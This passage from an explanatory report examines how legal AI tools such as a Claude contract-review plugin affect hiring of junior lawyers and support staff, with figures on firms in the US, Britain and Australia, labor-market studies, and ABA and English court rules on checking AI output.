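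Some law firms are also combining support jobs. Daily Journal's *AI reshapes legal support work but paralegals see opportunity* describes growing demand for people who can do a legal secretary's filing and bill clients for paralegal work. One person it quotes thinks AI is helping overworked paralegals rather than replacing them. The demand for combined roles and this person's view could both be right if firms keep their paralegals and let secretaries' jobs disappear.

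### Are law firms hiring fewer beginners?

The table shows three measures of entry-level hiring. The American figures come from Gray and Taylor (2026), *Employment for the Class of 2025*; the British ones from Legal Cheek, a website for aspiring lawyers; and the Australian ones from Robbie (2026), *AI is coming for BigLaw grads*.

| Employers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American law firms with more than 500 lawyers, graduates of 2024 and 2025 | about 7,130 | 6,588 | −7.5% |
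| 109 firms in Britain, trainee places on the 2026 and 2027 lists | 2,593 | 2,549 | −1.7% |
| MinterEllison, Australia, graduate intake | 104 | 72 | −31% |

#### The United States

The fall at the largest American firms was the first since the class of 2014. Yet 92.8% of the class of 2025 had a job by March 2026, the second-highest rate on record. Graduates found 7.7% fewer jobs than the year before, but there were also 7.0% fewer graduates. Much of the decline was unrelated to AI. The federal government froze hiring in January 2025, and the number of graduates it employed fell by 37%.

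The timing also makes the plugin an unlikely cause. Large American firms recruit mainly through summer associate programs, which are paid internships for law students. NALP (2025), the association that collects data on this recruiting, had already reported that many firms cut their 2024 and 2025 summer programs. Firms usually choose interns a year ahead, so any effect of the plugin on summer recruiting would mostly appear from the class of 2028.

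Nikia Gray, NALP's executive director, asked whether the decline was a correction after several years of unusually high hiring or a lasting change caused partly by generative AI. Entry-level hiring also fell after the 2008 financial crisis and again in 2015. Gray thought it was too early to tell from the figures, but advised law schools to be careful about admitting more students.

#### Britain and Australia

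British trainee numbers barely changed overall. Twenty-five firms offered more places, 24 offered fewer and 60 made no change. Linklaters cut its places from 100 to 60, which accounts for 40 of the net loss of 44.

Legal Cheek attributes most of the large cuts to solicitor apprenticeships, which let school leavers qualify over six years while they work. Apprenticeships explain only part of the reduction at Linklaters, which cut its yearly trainee places by 40 but takes about six apprentices a year. The firm said that it continues to invest in both programs and regularly reviews its recruitment plans, and that trainee numbers may vary from year to year.

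MinterEllison is the clearest example of a firm linking fewer jobs for new lawyers to AI. Rachel Banks, its chief people officer, said AI was making routine work, which graduates start on, more efficient, and clients increasingly wanted help with complex matters. But this is one firm's explanation of its own decision, and a firm may be more willing to talk about efficient technology than about weak demand.

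### Which jobs did Clifford Chance and Baker McKenzie cut?

The best-known law firm job cuts attributed to AI affected support staff, not lawyers. In October 2025 Clifford Chance, one of Britain's largest firms, told its London support staff that it planned to cut about 50 jobs and change another 35. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025) reported that the 50 jobs were in finance, human resources and IT. City AM's *Clifford Chance AI-driven redundancies hit London business service roles* gave the number of support staff in London as 550, so the planned cuts amount to about 9% of them.

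Clifford Chance reportedly gave its staff three reasons for the job cuts: more use of AI, less demand for some services and more work going to cheaper offices in Poland and India. City AM's headline makes AI sound like the main one. The firm declined to comment when Legal Cheek asked about those reasons (*AI reportedly to blame*, 2025). Its statement to Legal IT Insider mentioned new roles and revised teams (*Clifford Chance to cut around 10% of business services roles in London*, 2025).

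The cheaper offices could plausibly explain the job cuts on their own. According to Legal Business' *Clifford Chance to cut 10% of London business support staff*, the firm has about 60 staff in Delhi and Hyderabad and opened a legal center in Warsaw in 2024. Its revenue had risen 9% to £2.4 billion, so it wasn't short of money.

Clifford Chance has not cut its intake of new lawyers and still offers 100 trainee places a year, the most of any firm on Legal Cheek's list. Dimitrov (2026) reported in *Baker McKenzie, Clifford Chance and Macfarlanes among firms revealing autumn trainee retention* that the firm kept 37 of the 45 trainees who qualified in autumn 2026, or 82%, up from 76% in the spring.

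Baker McKenzie announced a larger cut in February 2026. Legal Cheek's *Baker McKenzie to cut business services roles as AI use grows* (2026) put it at roughly 600 support jobs worldwide, which the firm has not confirmed. Unlike Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie publicly named AI as one reason. Global Legal Post's *Baker McKenzie cites AI as it prepares to cut business services roles* lists research, marketing and secretarial work among the affected departments, so some of these jobs may involve work similar to what legal AI does.

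Baker McKenzie also had proportionally more support staff to cut than its competitors. In 2024, 62.1% of its employees were not lawyers, compared with an average of 48.5% at the 100 highest-earning American firms, according to ABA Journal's *Could BigLaw blame AI for staffing cuts*.

### What has happened to young workers in other occupations?

Studies of the whole labor market have larger samples than the legal figures but contain little information about lawyers. The most detailed, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations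 was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT was released.

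Anthropic found a weaker effect in an American government household survey. Since ChatGPT's release, the monthly rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a fall that was only just statistically significant. The rate did not fall among older workers, and unemployment in exposed occupations did not clearly rise. Anthropic noted that some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

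These findings apply better to paralegals than to lawyers. American students normally complete a four-year degree and then three years of law school, so few people aged 22 to 25 are lawyers, while many new paralegals are that age.

Borri and colleagues studied AI agents specifically, using 34.8 million job advertisements from American listed companies. They measured each company's exposure by how its share price moved with the use of agents. After Anthropic released a much more capable version of Claude Code in September 2025, companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 4.7% lower growth in job advertisements over six months. The effect was clear for non-senior jobs and statistically insignificant for senior ones. The sample excludes American law firms because they are not listed on the stock market, but it includes many companies with legal departments.

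Not all researchers find that juniors have done worse. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so something else must have started the decline.

### Fewer junior jobs or more legal work?

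Those who expect fewer junior jobs can point to law firms' hiring plans. Above the Law cites a December 2025 report by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting, in which most firms intended to favor experienced lawyers from other firms over beginners until 2027. If Claude does the first review, a firm needs people who can tell whether the review is right, and beginners often can't.

Those who expect more legal work argue that many people and companies go without a lawyer because of the price. Some evidence from the courts supports them. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of non-prisoner civil cases with someone representing themselves, across 89 American federal court districts, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. By 2025 it was 16.8%. The share rose 6.6 percentage points more than in prisoners' cases, where most people already represented themselves, or 5.7 points more after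 allowing for earlier trends.

The increase was largest where people had to write their own complaint, such as in civil rights cases, which fits the idea that AI was helping them write. The number of cases without self-represented parties also rose, by 21% from 2022 to 2025, so lawyers did not lose work overall. A person without a lawyer who sues a company can even create work for lawyers, because the company has to defend itself.

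But these were mostly individuals, and the plugin is for companies. Business clients appear to be moving work between law firms. In 2025 revenue at the 100 highest-earning American firms rose 13%, while hours billed at 50 of them rose only 0.1%. Midsize firms, which charge much less, billed about 5% more hours in the second half of the year. Clients had been moving routine work to cheaper firms long before generative AI, so AI didn't start this shift, though it may have sped it up.

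Higher revenue with flat hours does not create many jobs for beginners. Zhang and colleagues explain how cheaper AI could even raise top firms' prices. If clients take their routine work elsewhere, they leave these firms with the work on which they care least about price. A top firm could then earn more but have fewer simple tasks for new lawyers.

The two predictions can therefore both be true. The ten-person team in the example needed half a lawyer more than before, because it checked 1,800 more contracts and negotiated some of them. But Claude read every contract first, so most of the new work was checking and negotiating, which a company would rather give to someone with experience.

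### How would junior lawyers learn?

Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios in *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that junior work has always served two purposes, billing and training. A lawyer who has read several hundred liability clauses quickly notices an odd one, and clients have been paying for that training.

Suppose a firm pays a new lawyer $225,000, the median starting salary at the largest American firms, and bills 1,800 hours of that lawyer's time at $500 an hour. If AI removes 15% of those hours and the firm can't fill them with other work, it loses $135,000 in revenue, or 60% of the salary. The firm can still make a profit, but training the lawyer has become much more expensive.

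Each firm could avoid the expense of training beginners by hiring lawyers trained elsewhere. Mehta reports that 141 American and Canadian firms hired 3,296 experienced associates and 3,039 beginners in 2025. One year's figures do not show a trend, and firms have always hired from each other. But if most firms rely on others to train beginners, there will be too few experienced lawyers to hire a few years later, and their pay will rise.

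Checking Claude's reviews could become a form of training. A junior could review a contract alone, compare the result with Claude's and discuss the differences with a senior lawyer. This would take some of the time the firm hoped to save, so firms may do it only if they expect the junior to stay. Law schools could also take on more of this training. Jake Goldenfein of Melbourne Law School told Robbie that the school wants students to have "extremely sharp critical capacity" instead of training in particular tools that will soon be out of date.

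### What do professional rules require?

Rules on unauthorized practice, which each US state sets for itself, limit who can give legal advice or represent others, but they do not stop a company from using AI on its own contracts. A contract manager who approves an NDA for an employer is generally acting for the company as a party to the deal, not selling legal advice. An outsourcing company that reviews other companies' contracts using Claude without a lawyer runs a much greater risk of breaking these rules. A company also generally needs a licensed lawyer to represent it in federal court.

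England reserves fewer kinds of work for lawyers. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, the reserved work includes conducting litigation, speaking for others in most courts and preparing certain documents about land. Anyone can advise on an ordinary supply contract, so English law protects fewer of the jobs that the plugin affects.

A lawyer who uses AI remains responsible for the result. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to be competent, to protect confidential information and to supervise assistants who are not lawyers. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the association applied these duties to generative AI and said that managers should set clear policies and make sure staff are trained. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, so a summary for internal use may need less than a brief for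 a court.

England's High Court took a similar view in June 2025. Ruling on two cases with false citations, it warned that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also said that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers have to take practical steps to make sure this happens.

Lawyers' duty to check AI's work preserves some work for them. If reviewing a contract used to take three hours and properly checking the AI's review takes one, AI can save at most two thirds of the time. But the amount of checking required depends on the tool, so a more reliable model could reduce that hour too.

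Billing rules affect who benefits from the saving. Under the same American opinion, a lawyer who charges by the hour can bill only for the time spent, including checking the AI's work. If AI cuts a three-hour review to one hour, the client pays for one hour. A firm that wants to keep some of the saving has to agree a fixed fee, which must still be reasonable.
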